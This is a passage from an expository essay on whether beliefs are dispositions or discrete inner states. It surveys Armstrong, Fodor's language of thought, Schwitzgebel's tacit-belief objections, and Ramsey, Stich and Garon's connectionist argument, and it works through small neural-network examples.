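Armstrong also held that a disposition is identical with its basis. On this view, the brittleness of a glass is its molecular structure, described in terms of breaking. He called the contrast between dispositional and categorical properties verbal and said, in a phrase McKitrick quotes, that it "cuts no ontological ice".

He applied this to the mind in two steps. He first argued that when we call something a mental state, we mean that it is a state in someone that tends to bring about certain behaviour. He then held, on scientific grounds, that the state that does this is a brain state. So the mental state is that brain state, much as the burglar may turn out to be the night watchman. This identification is attractive because it explains how a belief can cause an action. If the traveller's belief about Paris is a brain state that helps to cause the booking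 of a ticket, then the belief helps to cause it too.

Armstrong did not think beliefs were just like brittleness, though. In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) quotes three differences that Armstrong gave in his 1973 book and disputes all of them.

The first difference is that the concept of brittleness includes a trigger, namely a blow, whereas the concept of belief includes none. Paterson answers that twisting or dropping a brittle glass can also break it, as can singing loudly enough at the right pitch. The second difference is that brittleness shows itself in only one way, while the belief that the earth is flat need not show itself in any one way. Paterson answers that brittle things can crack, splinter or shatter.

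These replies show that the differences are matters of degree, but the degree matters here. Every way of breaking a glass strains its material, so it is reasonable to expect one structure to explain them all. Naming Paris, drawing an inference from the fact and buying a ticket have much less in common. Armstrong's second difference therefore makes it riskier to assume a single basis for a belief than for brittleness.

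His third difference concerns structure. Someone may believe that the cat is on the mat, that the cat is asleep and that the cat is black. These beliefs share an element, and Armstrong thought that the states underlying them must too. Paterson denies this. A machine that represents the movements of players on a basketball court might use one mechanism to represent a player running between two corners and a different one to represent a similar run between the other two.

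The dispute about the machine concerns shared-part unity. Armstrong wanted the belief that the cat is asleep to share a part with the belief that the cat is black. That requirement allows several separate states to underlie the belief that the cat is asleep, as long as each contains the part for the cat.

### Three theses

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses About Dispositions*, accepted Armstrong's demand for a basis but rejected his identification. They held that:

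- every disposition has a causal basis;
- the disposition is distinct from its basis;
- the disposition itself causes nothing.

They argue for the first thesis from what it means to be fragile, starting with deterministic worlds and then extending the argument to worlds where chance plays a part. A fragile glass would break if someone knocked it. If the world is deterministic, then in the nearest possible situation where someone knocks it, an earlier condition is enough to cause the breaking. The properties of the glass that belong to that condition are the basis. McKitrick objects that even if some property of the glass must help to cause the breaking, that property might be the fragility itself. The first thesis therefore establishes little without the second.

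The argument for the second thesis is that crystal and eggshells are both fragile but have different structures. If fragility were identical with both structures, the structures would be identical with each other, which they are not. Prior and her colleagues concluded that fragility is the more general property of having *some* structure that makes a thing break easily.

The third thesis follows if one sufficient cause rules out any others. When the glass is knocked, its molecular structure is enough to make it break, so there is, in their words, "nothing left for any other properties to do".

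Armstrong and the rival view disagree about whether the traveller's belief caused the booking. Armstrong would say that it did, because the belief is the brain state that caused the booking. On the rival view, the belief is the property of having some state or other that produces the right behaviour, so the brain state caused the booking but the belief did not. Saying that the traveller bought the ticket because of this belief would still be informative. We would learn that the traveller was in some state of the right kind, which rules out, for example, that the purchase was a slip of the finger.

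Many philosophers are reluctant to accept that beliefs cause nothing. Some reply that a particular glass's fragility is identical with that glass's structure, even though fragility in general is not identical with any one structure. McKitrick tests this reply by imagining a scale that shows only whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. A 21-pound package tips it. If the package's weighing more than 20 pounds is the same thing as its weighing 21 pounds, then so is its weighing less than 30 pounds. We would then have to say, absurdly, that its weighing less than 30 pounds tipped the scale.

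McKitrick prefers to deny that a sufficient cause excludes all others. If a package tips a scale, its weighing 21 pounds may have been enough to do so, but it would be odd to conclude that its weighing more than 20 pounds was irrelevant. Kistler takes a similar view in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*. Armstrong and his critics agree, Kistler notes, that only the underlying microscopic properties have any effects. Kistler rejects that assumption and argues that a disposition can be distinct from its basis and still help to cause its manifestations. If so, a belief about Paris could be a cause without being identical with any particular brain state.

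### One basis, two or six

Armstrong's argument applies separately to each of the traveller's six dispositions, so it doesn't require a single basis for all of them, even though the phrase "the basis" of a belief has suggested one so far. There are several ways to supply the bases it does require.

In the simplest arrangement, the traveller has one record of the fact, and all six dispositions depend on it. Destroying the record would remove all six. If the traveller learned that the capital had moved to Lyon, changing the record would correct all six at once.

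A second arrangement has two records. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Owens quotes, suggested in 1983 that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one for speech and another for the rest of behaviour. The traveller's speech would depend on one record and the choice of train on the other. As evidence that the two can differ, Stich cited an experiment on people with insomnia. Those given a dummy pill that supposedly relieved insomnia took longer than usual to fall asleep. The experimenters had predicted this, reasoning that people who still felt restless after such a pill would infer that their thoughts were unusually troubling. But when asked, the participants denied that the pill had affected how long they took to fall asleep.

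Owens adds the example of patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. When a picture appears only on the left side of the visual field, such a patient can draw it with the left hand while denying having seen anything.

The insomnia experiment shows at most that people can misreport why they did something. The surgical cases are closer to what Stich had in mind, but they involve damaged brains and conflicting dispositions. Neither result shows that an ordinary person stores a fact about Paris twice. But they make it reasonable to ask whether one does, since speech and action could also agree because two separate records happen to match.

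Owens sees no reason in principle to stop at two records. In a third arrangement, the traveller has six, one for each disposition, all produced by the same geography lesson. Damage to one would remove one disposition and leave the other five. If the capital moved to Lyon, the news would have to reach every record. If it missed one, the traveller might announce that the capital was Lyon and then board the train to Paris.

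All three travellers pass Armstrong's test because, even while they sleep, something actual inside them makes it true that they have each disposition. But the fact that every disposition has a basis does not imply that they all share one, just as the fact that every lamp has a switch does not imply that one switch controls all the lamps.

Even a single disposition can have more than one basis in the same object. J. L. Mackie's example was a cloth that absorbs water both into its fibres and into the spaces between them. Its absorbency has two bases, the molecular structure of the fibres and the pattern of the weave. An opponent might object that the belief is really one disposition with six ways of showing itself, but it would not follow that the belief needs only one basis.

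### From a basis to a single state

Armstrong's wording suggests that he wanted more than his argument establishes. In the passage about the cat, he refers to "the state which is the belief", and his definition of a mental state includes the phrase "a state of the person". But it is easy to use the singular without meaning exactly one state, and his general statement about dispositions requires only some non-dispositional state or property. In these passages he seems to assume, without arguing for it, that a belief is one state.

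Suppose that each of the six records has an equal claim to be the belief. The belief can't be identical with all of them, because they would then be identical with one another. Someone who is certain of the identity thesis, that a belief is identical with its basis, could conclude that no believer is built this way. Paterson instead concludes that dispositions are not identical with their bases, since one object can have several bases for a single disposition at the same time.

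Armstrong could also identify the belief with all six records together. It would not matter much that five of them are idle when the traveller books the train, just as a car's brakes can stop it when only the front pair works. But any six records, however unrelated, make up a collection, and if a collection can count as one state, then requiring one state excludes nobody. So the identity thesis leads to single-state unity only with the further premise that a belief must be a state in its own right, not just several states counted together.

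Everyday explanations of behaviour provide another reason, probably the most natural one, to expect a single state behind a belief's dispositions. We say that the traveller answered "Paris" because of a belief that Paris is the capital, and booked the ticket because of the same belief. If a belief is an inner cause, and both explanations refer to the same belief, a single state must have caused both the answer and the booking.

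Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's account shows how to resist it. On their view, both explanations mention the same belief, but the belief is not the cause in either. Each explanation implies only that some suitable state was the cause, and that could be one state for the answer and another for the booking. A critic who thinks that beliefs are causes can keep this reply. If McKitrick or Kistler is right, a belief can be a cause and still be distinct from the states underneath it, so the same belief could cause both the answer and the booking even if the underlying states differed.

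Owens goes further and denies that we ascribe a disposition by picking out a particular internal state. His main target is an argument from Mumford that resembles Armstrong's reasoning about the brain. Mumford argues that fragility is the occupant of a certain causal role, that a molecular structure is the occupant of that role, and that fragility is therefore that structure. Helen Steward objected that "fragility" might instead name the property of *having* something that plays the role, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. Owens thinks Mumford can answer Steward, but that the argument still fails because its premises are both plausible only if "the occupant" means something different in each.

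Owens holds that we ascribe beliefs to describe a person's overall profile of dispositions to act, think and feel. He also argues on practical grounds that if "belief" names a single state behind both speech and action, and psychologists discovered that separate states lie behind them, it would follow that nobody believes anything. Most people would sooner accept that the brain is organised oddly than that nobody has ever believed that Paris is the capital of France.

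Dispositions still need a basis. Owens holds that they supervene on categorical properties, which means that two people could not differ in their dispositions without some non-dispositional difference in them or in their surroundings. So he can agree with Armstrong that something distinguishes the sleeping traveller who would say "Paris" from the one who would say "Lyon", while denying that "belief" names it.

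## Fodor's demand for a separate state that carries the content

Owens denied that "belief" names an internal state. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that it does, and that a mature psychology would confirm that such states exist, have content and cause behaviour. He defended this view, intentional realism, in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006) reprints that book's opening chapter.

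### Three conditions

Fodor says that a psychology accepts beliefs and desires if it includes states that meet three conditions:

- They are right or wrong about the world, or satisfied or frustrated by it. Beliefs can be true or false, and desires can be fulfilled or not.
- They have causal powers. Events around a person cause them, and they cause behaviour and one another.
- The generalisations behind everyday explanations of behaviour are largely true of them.

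Hamlet, for example, believes that his uncle killed his father. What the uncle did makes this belief true, and Fodor holds that the same belief causes Hamlet to treat his mother badly. This conflicts with Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's account, on which the belief itself would cause nothing.

Fodor deliberately left the third condition loose. He expected psychologists to overturn much of common sense, as they already had by discovering how much of the mind is unconscious. But he could not imagine a psychology of action that gave up the basic links between what people believe, what they want and what they try to do.

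### Explaining by content

Fodor's first argument for such states is that nobody can explain behaviour without them. Suppose a lecturer tells a colleague on the phone, "I'll be at your airport on Thursday", and then arrives that day. People generally do what they say they will, so the call gives the colleague good reason to expect the lecturer. But no known regularity covers the call and the arrival when they are described only as sounds and bodily movements. The lecturer could have made the same promise by email and reached the airport by many different routes.

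The generalisations that do work refer to content. One of Fodor's runs roughly as follows:

If someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q, and believes that they can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring about Q.

For the traveller, P could be attending the meeting and Q going to Paris. For someone else, P could be staying dry and Q carrying an umbrella. The generalisation covers both because P and Q can be anything, as long as the same P appears in the desire and the first belief, and the same Q appears in both beliefs and the attempt. Someone who wants to attend the meeting and believes that staying dry requires an umbrella has no reason yet to act.

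Trains of thought also follow content. In "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes finds a dummy bell-rope hanging from a ventilator to a bed clamped to the floor. He suspects that the rope is a bridge for something, thinks of a snake, and remembers that the doctor keeps creatures from India. These thoughts cause Holmes to reach his conclusion, and they also give Watson good reasons to accept it. Fodor thought that a psychology without content could not explain this match between causes and reasons.

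These arguments make a good case that content matters to what people do, but they give much less support to the idea that each belief is one state. When Fodor says that the same belief is both true and a cause, he is describing a single episode, such as Hamlet's cruelty to Gertrude. It doesn't follow that the state behind one action is also the state behind another. Fodor's generalisation would be true even of the traveller with two records, if both had the content that Paris is the capital of France.

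### Sentences in the head

To explain how a physical mechanism could move from thought to thought in a way that respects what the thoughts mean, Fodor proposed that thinking is a kind of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* divides this idea into two claims. The first is that mental processes are causal processes that operate on the syntax (the form or structure) of mental representations. The second is that attitudes such as belief are relations between people and those representations.

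A simple machine shows how this could work. It stores strings of symbols and follows one rule: if one string has the form "X or Y" and another has the form "not X", it writes down Y. If it contains "the meeting is in Lyon or the meeting is in Paris" and "not the meeting is in Lyon", it writes "the meeting is in Paris". The machine only compares the shapes of the symbols, but whenever the first two strings are true, the third is too.

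Fodor concluded that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, which has its own vocabulary and grammar. To believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". Someone who merely wanted Paris to be the capital would have the same sentence in a "desire box". The boxes stand for roles a sentence can play and need not correspond to particular places in the brain.

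Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, two current defenders of this picture, add that the metaphor leaves open how memory is organised. They favour the fragmented memory described earlier.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, characterise a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together:

- It has separate parts, so that the part for "square" could disappear from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
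- A part keeps its identity in different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It can apply a predicate to a subject to make something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
- It has logical symbols such as "not", "or" and "if".
- Its representations are available for automatic inference, without help from a spoken language.
- Its symbols can be abstract, so that one can stand for a bottle of no particular shape or colour.

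Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that a system might lack some of these properties and still have a language of thought, and they accept that minds use images, maps and other formats. The first four properties concern how representations combine and share parts, as does Martin Davies' separate argument for a language of thought. Evidence for those four properties is therefore relevant mainly to shared-part unity.

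### A program that wants its queen out early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". It explicitly represented many other things, and its habit with the queen emerged from how it processed them.

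Fodor replied by distinguishing the rules a program follows from the representations it works on. A rule can be built into the machinery without appearing anywhere as a sentence. Some rules have to be, because a machine that looked up every rule would need a further rule for applying what it found. But the chess program chooses moves by comparing positions on the board, and it can't do that without representing them. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". No thought about getting the queen out early ever occurs as a step in the program's processing, so attributing that thought to the program is not one of the theory's core cases. Fodor compared his theory to the claim that water is H₂O, which is strictly true only of pure samples, even though people also call tap water "water".

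This is reasonable to say about the chess program, but if Fodor can set aside as derivative any belief that lacks its own representation, no example could ever count against him. He needs a way to identify core cases without first looking for the representation. His own arguments suggest asking whether the belief serves as a premise. The traveller's belief about Paris passes this test when the traveller uses it to work out where the meeting is. The harder problem is that a great many other beliefs about the same subject seem to pass it too.

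### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, the view of Fodor and Mandelbaum. He describes it by four theses:

- *Presence*: in standard cases, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in their mind.
- *Discreteness*: the representation is either there or not, with few and brief exceptions.
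- *Kinematics*: rational actions and inferences result from beliefs and desires interacting because of their specific contents, or because of structural features that correspond to those contents.
- *Specificity*: a given action comes from activating certain of these representations rather than other, closely related ones.

The second thesis causes the trouble with in-between belief discussed earlier. Against the last two, Schwitzgebel raises what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She might have gone because she believed that there was beer in the fridge, that there was beer in the refrigerator door, that there were at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge, or that there was cheap beer in the usual place. Schwitzgebel imagines nine features that such a belief could mention, including location, brand, price and number, with ten ways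 of specifying each. That gives a billion candidate contents. For Cynthia to believe them all, the ten ways must be compatible descriptions of the same beer, such as "in the kitchen" and "in the fridge door".

If Specificity is true, an exact set of representations got Cynthia off the couch. The set might have contained one of the billion representations, or 37 of them, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel finds it absurd that there would be a hidden fact about which ones it contained. He compares this to asking for the one sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War. Someone who explains Cynthia's trip by saying that she believes there is beer in the fridge does not seem to need a brain scan to prove them right.

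The argument works well against the view that everyday belief reports copy the wording of inner sentences, but less well against a representationalist who doesn't require them to match. When a shop's computer reads a stock record, there is a fact about which record it read, even though a billion different sentences could truthfully describe its contents. Cynthia might likewise have used one record, whose content everyday reports describe only roughly. If a scan showed that the record mentioned Lucky Lager, we would probably say that the scan added detail to the ordinary explanation, not that it proved the explanation wrong. But this reply assumes that Cynthia has few records and a great many beliefs, so it gives up Presence for most of those beliefs.

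### Beliefs that nobody stored

Dennett observed that most people believe wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although the thought has probably never occurred to them. Similarly, if Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge, she presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on. She would agree with any of these if asked, and would be surprised to find it false. By that standard she has infinitely many beliefs, but nobody thinks she stores infinitely many representations.

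From the late 1970s, several representationalists answered by distinguishing core beliefs from tacit ones. A core belief has its own stored representation, while a tacit belief is one the person can quickly derive from core beliefs. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. From this and her knowledge that Lucky Lager is cheap, she can quickly work out that there are fewer than five bottles, that there is beer in the refrigerator and that some of it is cheap.

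The first of Schwitzgebel's three objections is that tacit beliefs become the normal case. Even if Cynthia explicitly represented only one per cent of her billion beliefs about beer, she would need ten million representations for this small part of her life.

The second is that swift derivation counts too many propositions as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people do not seem to believe this about 112 until they have done the sum. Before that, they are only disposed to come to believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that if a person's representations contradict each other anywhere, every proposition follows from them, so the person would tacitly believe everything. This point seems weaker, because what a person can swiftly derive depends on how their mind works,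 and people who hold contradictory views don't go on to infer arbitrary propositions from them.

The third objection is that no evidence supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone could find such evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree, because they expect that retrieving a stored representation usually takes less time than inferring something from it. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets should judge "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They limit this prediction to cases where other things are equal, because recalling a rarely used password can take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate such differences from the time needed to process the sentences.

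Researchers could reduce that problem by controlling what people learn. They could tell one group that a fridge contains Lucky Lager and another that it contains beer, then time both groups on the same two sentences. Each group might be faster on the sentence it had learned, though familiarity with the words could explain some of that. So "untestable" is probably too strong, but even a clear result would not justify a sharp division across all of a person's beliefs.

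Tacit belief is a bigger problem for the demand for separate states than for the idea of a common source. Suppose the traveller has a single record that represents Paris as both the French capital and the largest city on the Seine. The belief that Paris is the capital of France would have no state of its own, since the same record would also supply the belief that the largest city on the Seine is a capital. But all six of the traveller's dispositions could still depend on that record.

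### One big map

A representationalist could go further and say that Cynthia has one complex representation, something like a map of the kitchen. It shows where the fridge is and where the beer is inside it, with labels for brands and blurred edges where she is unsure. All billion sentences would then be partial descriptions of the map, and we would not need to ask which of them caused her to act.

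One of Schwitzgebel's replies is that a map contains more than its owner believes. If the map includes a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry does not believe this just by having the map. Another reply is that nobody can hold such a complicated representation in mind at once. Cynthia would have to use some part or aspect of it, and the original problem returns when we ask which one.

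He also asks where the map ends. Cynthia believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the fridge is near the table, that the table came from Ikea and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. If each of these beliefs has its own map, there are again too many representations to choose from. If the maps overlap, the same problem remains, and we also need a speculative account of how they overlap. If they are all parts of a single map of the world, that map is active whenever Cynthia thinks about anything, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieves one belief instead of another.

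The reply about using part of the map is not decisive, since a driver can use one corner of a road map even if nobody can say exactly where the corner ends. The worry about where the map stops is more serious, at least for Fodor. A map of the world would be an inner state with content, and it would underlie all of Cynthia's dispositions toward the beer. But it would equally underlie her dispositions toward Ikea, so it could not be the separate state that Fodor wanted for each belief.

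Maps also lack some of the features that made inner sentences attractive. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that moving a marker on a map changes the location it represents, whereas "John" stands for the same person wherever it appears in a sentence. A conditional such as "if there is no beer, my roommate drank it" is also hard to draw on a map. Adding logical symbols would bring back part of the inner language that the map was supposed to replace.

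### Can dispositions explain how beliefs change?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's positive case is that psychologists have discovered laws about beliefs, and that these laws make sense only if beliefs are inner representations. They cite findings about each stage of a belief's life:

- *Acquisition*: there is some evidence that people take in a claim automatically, even when they consciously reject it.
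- *Storage*: a claim that people rejected because it came from a poor source can become more convincing over time, as its connection with the source fades. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.
- *Change*: evidence against a belief causes discomfort, called dissonance, and people tend to relieve it in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the most rational.

Their main example of dissonance is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time on a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter of a turn at a time. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did. If rewards simply made an activity more appealing, the $20 group should have liked it more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by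 a conflict among beliefs. People in the $1 group believed that they were good people and that they had lied for almost nothing. They relieved the conflict by coming to believe that the task was fun, in which case they had not lied.

In a second experiment, on inference, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed participants a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then showed a "3" too briefly for participants to notice it consciously, and this made participants quicker to respond to an "8". Showing an "8" in the same way did not make them quicker to respond to a "3". This pattern matches the logic of the sentence, since the 8 follows from the 3 but not the reverse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that people automatically apply rules to the structure of their thoughts, much as Fodor proposed.

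They argue that dispositionalists can describe these results but cannot explain them. In particular, they find it hard to see why a disposition would grow stronger over time if nothing ever triggered it. But brittleness is a disposition, and a rubber band in a drawer grows more brittle every year without anyone stretching it, because its material changes. Dispositionalists can likewise explain the sleeper effect by a change in memory, and they can even agree that what changes is a representation. Schwitzgebel claims only that believing does not consist in having that representation.

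Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this concedes too much. They see no reason to deny that beliefs are representations if representations explain everything interesting that beliefs do. This is a fair challenge, and how strong it is depends on how much of the pattern representations explain.

Neither experiment shows that a single state lies behind a belief. The main result of the dissonance study is a change in how participants rated the task. To show that one state had changed, researchers would need to find that participants' other dispositions had changed too, such as what they would tell a close friend or whether they would willingly turn the knobs again. In the inference experiment, participants had read the conditional sentence moments before, so the result is weak evidence of how they store beliefs they have held for years.

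### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

Fodor wanted to vindicate common sense, so he needed common sense to treat beliefs as inner causes. He stipulated that it does, adding that he found this intuitively plausible. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, looked for evidence of this in the psychological research on how people explain behaviour and found none.

Curry relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Suppose Patrick goes to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent because he believes there is one inside. The belief is a *dependence* cause if Patrick would not have gone without it. It is a *producing* cause if it is a working part of the mechanism that moved him. Ryle could accept that the belief is a dependence cause, as brittleness is when a glass breaks, since the glass would not have broken if it had not been brittle. Fodor's view requires the belief to be a producing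 cause.

By about age four, most children can explicitly recognise that someone else has a false belief. This shows they understand that people act on their own view of the world, but the tests were not designed to find out whether children picture that view as an inner mechanism. Studies show that adults explain intentional actions with reasons and accidental movements with mere causes. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, when an outcome depended on two people who had both acted intentionally, participants rated them as similarly important causes, even though one had no direct physical connection with the outcome. Curry takes this to suggest that when people explain intentional behaviour, they care about what it depends on, not what produces it. The evidence is indirect, since Lombrozo asked about people causing outcomes, not beliefs causing actions.

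The best-known argument on the other side comes from Donald Davidson. Patrick may believe both that Soylent is filling and that it is delicious, and either would be a good reason to fetch some. If he fetches it only because it is filling, something must connect that belief, and not the other, to his action. Davidson thought the connection had to be causal production. Curry replies that the two beliefs explain different actions, fetching a drink hungrily and fetching it gluttonously, and that each action manifests a different pattern of dispositions.

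This reply may only move the problem. An obvious explanation of what made Patrick's walk a hungry one is that his hunger, together with his belief that Soylent is filling, caused it. A follower of Ryle could say instead that Patrick would have stayed on the couch if he had just eaten. But suppose he would have gone anyway, for the taste. Then his walk did not depend on his hunger, yet it still seems possible that hunger moved him. Cases like this are the hardest for Curry, who says he has not shown that Davidson's conclusion is false.

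Curry's argument concerns what people ordinarily mean by "belief", so it does little to weaken Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case, which rests on experiments. They admit that their theory fits badly with everyday judgements about who believes what. The argument is more damaging to Fodor, who relied on common sense to say what beliefs are. If people do not ordinarily think of beliefs as producing causes, then discovering that the brain contains no such states would refute Fodor's psychology without showing that nobody believes anything.

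## Whether distributed networks leave room for beliefs

Fodor expected psychology to show that beliefs are real by finding separate internal states that carry their content. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that one kind of neural network has no such states, and that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs. Connectionism is the project of explaining the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, and eliminativism about beliefs is the view that nobody has any.

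### Many facts in the same weights

A card index keeps each fact on its own card, so you can remove one without changing the others. Neural networks often don't separate facts this way. In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described them as networks of simple units, each of which influences others by its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.

Imagine a very small network with two input units, one output unit and therefore two weights. An output of 1 means "true" and an output of 0 means "false". Suppose the code for "Dogs have fur" is (1, 2) and the code for "Fish have eggs" is (2, −1). With weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the network accepts the sentence about dogs and rejects the one about fish:

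- Dogs have fur: (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.4) = 1
- Fish have eggs: (2 × 0.2) + (−1 × 0.4) = 0

To make it accept both sentences, we have to change the weights to 0.6 and 0.2:

- Dogs have fur: (1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.2) = 1
- Fish have eggs: (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.2) = 1

Correcting one answer required changing both weights, and each weight contributes to both answers, so neither weight alone stores the fact about fish. With this kind of distributed storage, a single weight in a large network can help store many facts.

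### Three claims about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues thought that distributed storage conflicts with three claims that folk psychology makes about beliefs. They called the combination propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
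- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and everyday generalisations refer to that content, as when we expect people who see a dog nearby to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs play a causal role in producing other mental states and, in the end, behaviour.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) doubts that anyone can lose exactly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. This is a small correction, since his unrelated beliefs can stay as they were.

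Together, the three claims imply that there is usually a fact about which belief a person used on a given occasion. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that he used one, the other or both, and that there is typically a definite answer as to which. This assumption is more modest than the one Schwitzgebel attacked with Cynthia's billion beliefs about beer. It is much more natural to ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train than to ask whether Cynthia relied on her belief that there is beer in the fridge or her belief that there is beer in the fridge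 door.

### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built a network to show how a memory could lack such states. The network, called Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. They trained the network to classify ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence had been in its training.

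If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this network has 68 weights. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to produce a given output. They contrasted this network with an older type of model, the semantic network, in which each proposition has its own node. Researchers can delete one of these nodes or check whether a search of the memory reached it.

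Network B went through the same training as network A, with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", whereas adding a card to a card index leaves the other cards unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues added that countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that nothing in connectionist theory would identify what they have in common. Folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which we can generalise, but connectionist psychology would not.

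Comparing Networks A and B gives weaker evidence for distributed storage than it seems to, because training normally starts from random weights. Two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably differ in most of their weights too. The effect of adding "Fish have eggs" would be clearer if both networks started with the same weights, or if the sentence were taught to a trained copy of Network A. Network A alone is better evidence for distributed storage, because its four hidden units have to store all sixteen sentences.

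### The conditional conclusion

The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a theory, and it says that beliefs are discrete, contentful causes.
2. Networks that store information as A and B do contain no discrete, contentful causes.
3. So if such networks turn out to be the best account of human memory, nothing in people fits folk psychology's description of beliefs.
4. In that case there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

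Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like their networks, then people have no beliefs. They called the networks "tiny toys" and thought it too early to say whether human memory does work this way. They also required that the network be a psychological theory in its own right, because a description of the hardware that runs a mind made of inner sentences would not rival folk psychology. They expected Fodor to welcome the argument, since anyone certain that people have beliefs can conclude from it that human memory is not like Network A.

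### Is anything in the network separate?

Several critics deny step 2. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically very different. Talk of beliefs might do this even if it does not pick out discrete states of the processing. Egan argues that a state can be a discrete cause in one science even if it is only an arbitrary collection of parts in the terms of a lower-level science. Egan's example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is not ideal because biochemists can trace the disease to a single changed letter of DNA. Ramsey and colleagues themselves provide a better example. A computer may scatter the parts of a stored sentence across its memory, making the sentence hard to locate by looking at the memory, but a user can still erase that sentence and no other.

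They admitted that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely.

One suggestion was that beliefs are patterns of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each of the other sentences produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Ned Block and Frank Jackson then suggested that the belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which does last. The reply was that such dispositions are not separate causes, since nobody can say that the disposition concerning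 the train helped to produce Clouseau's conclusion while the one concerning the hotel did nothing.

Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994) offers a network as a counterexample to the assumption behind this reply, that if some weights are active, everything stored in them is active too. According to Egan, researchers can add or delete a single representation in this network, even though the representation is spread across it.

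The two-weight network shows how this is possible. Teaching it that fish have eggs changed its weights by 0.4 and −0.2. If we subtract those amounts, the network rejects "Fish have eggs" again and still accepts "Dogs have fur". When the input is "Fish have eggs", the change contributes (2 × 0.4) + (−1 × −0.2) = 1, which is the network's whole answer. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the change contributes (1 × 0.4) + (2 × −0.2) = 0. The record of the fact about fish therefore has no effect on the answer about dogs, although the network uses both of the weights that store it.

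The example works neatly because of how the two codes are chosen. If they overlapped more, changing one answer would disturb the other. Network A also has a hidden layer, which makes contributions harder to separate. The example therefore shows that distributed storage does not rule out separate records, but not that Network A contains them. A defender of step 2 could say that anything with its own separate effects is not truly distributed. But that would make step 2 true by definition and leave open whether any given network, including Network A, is distributed in that sense.

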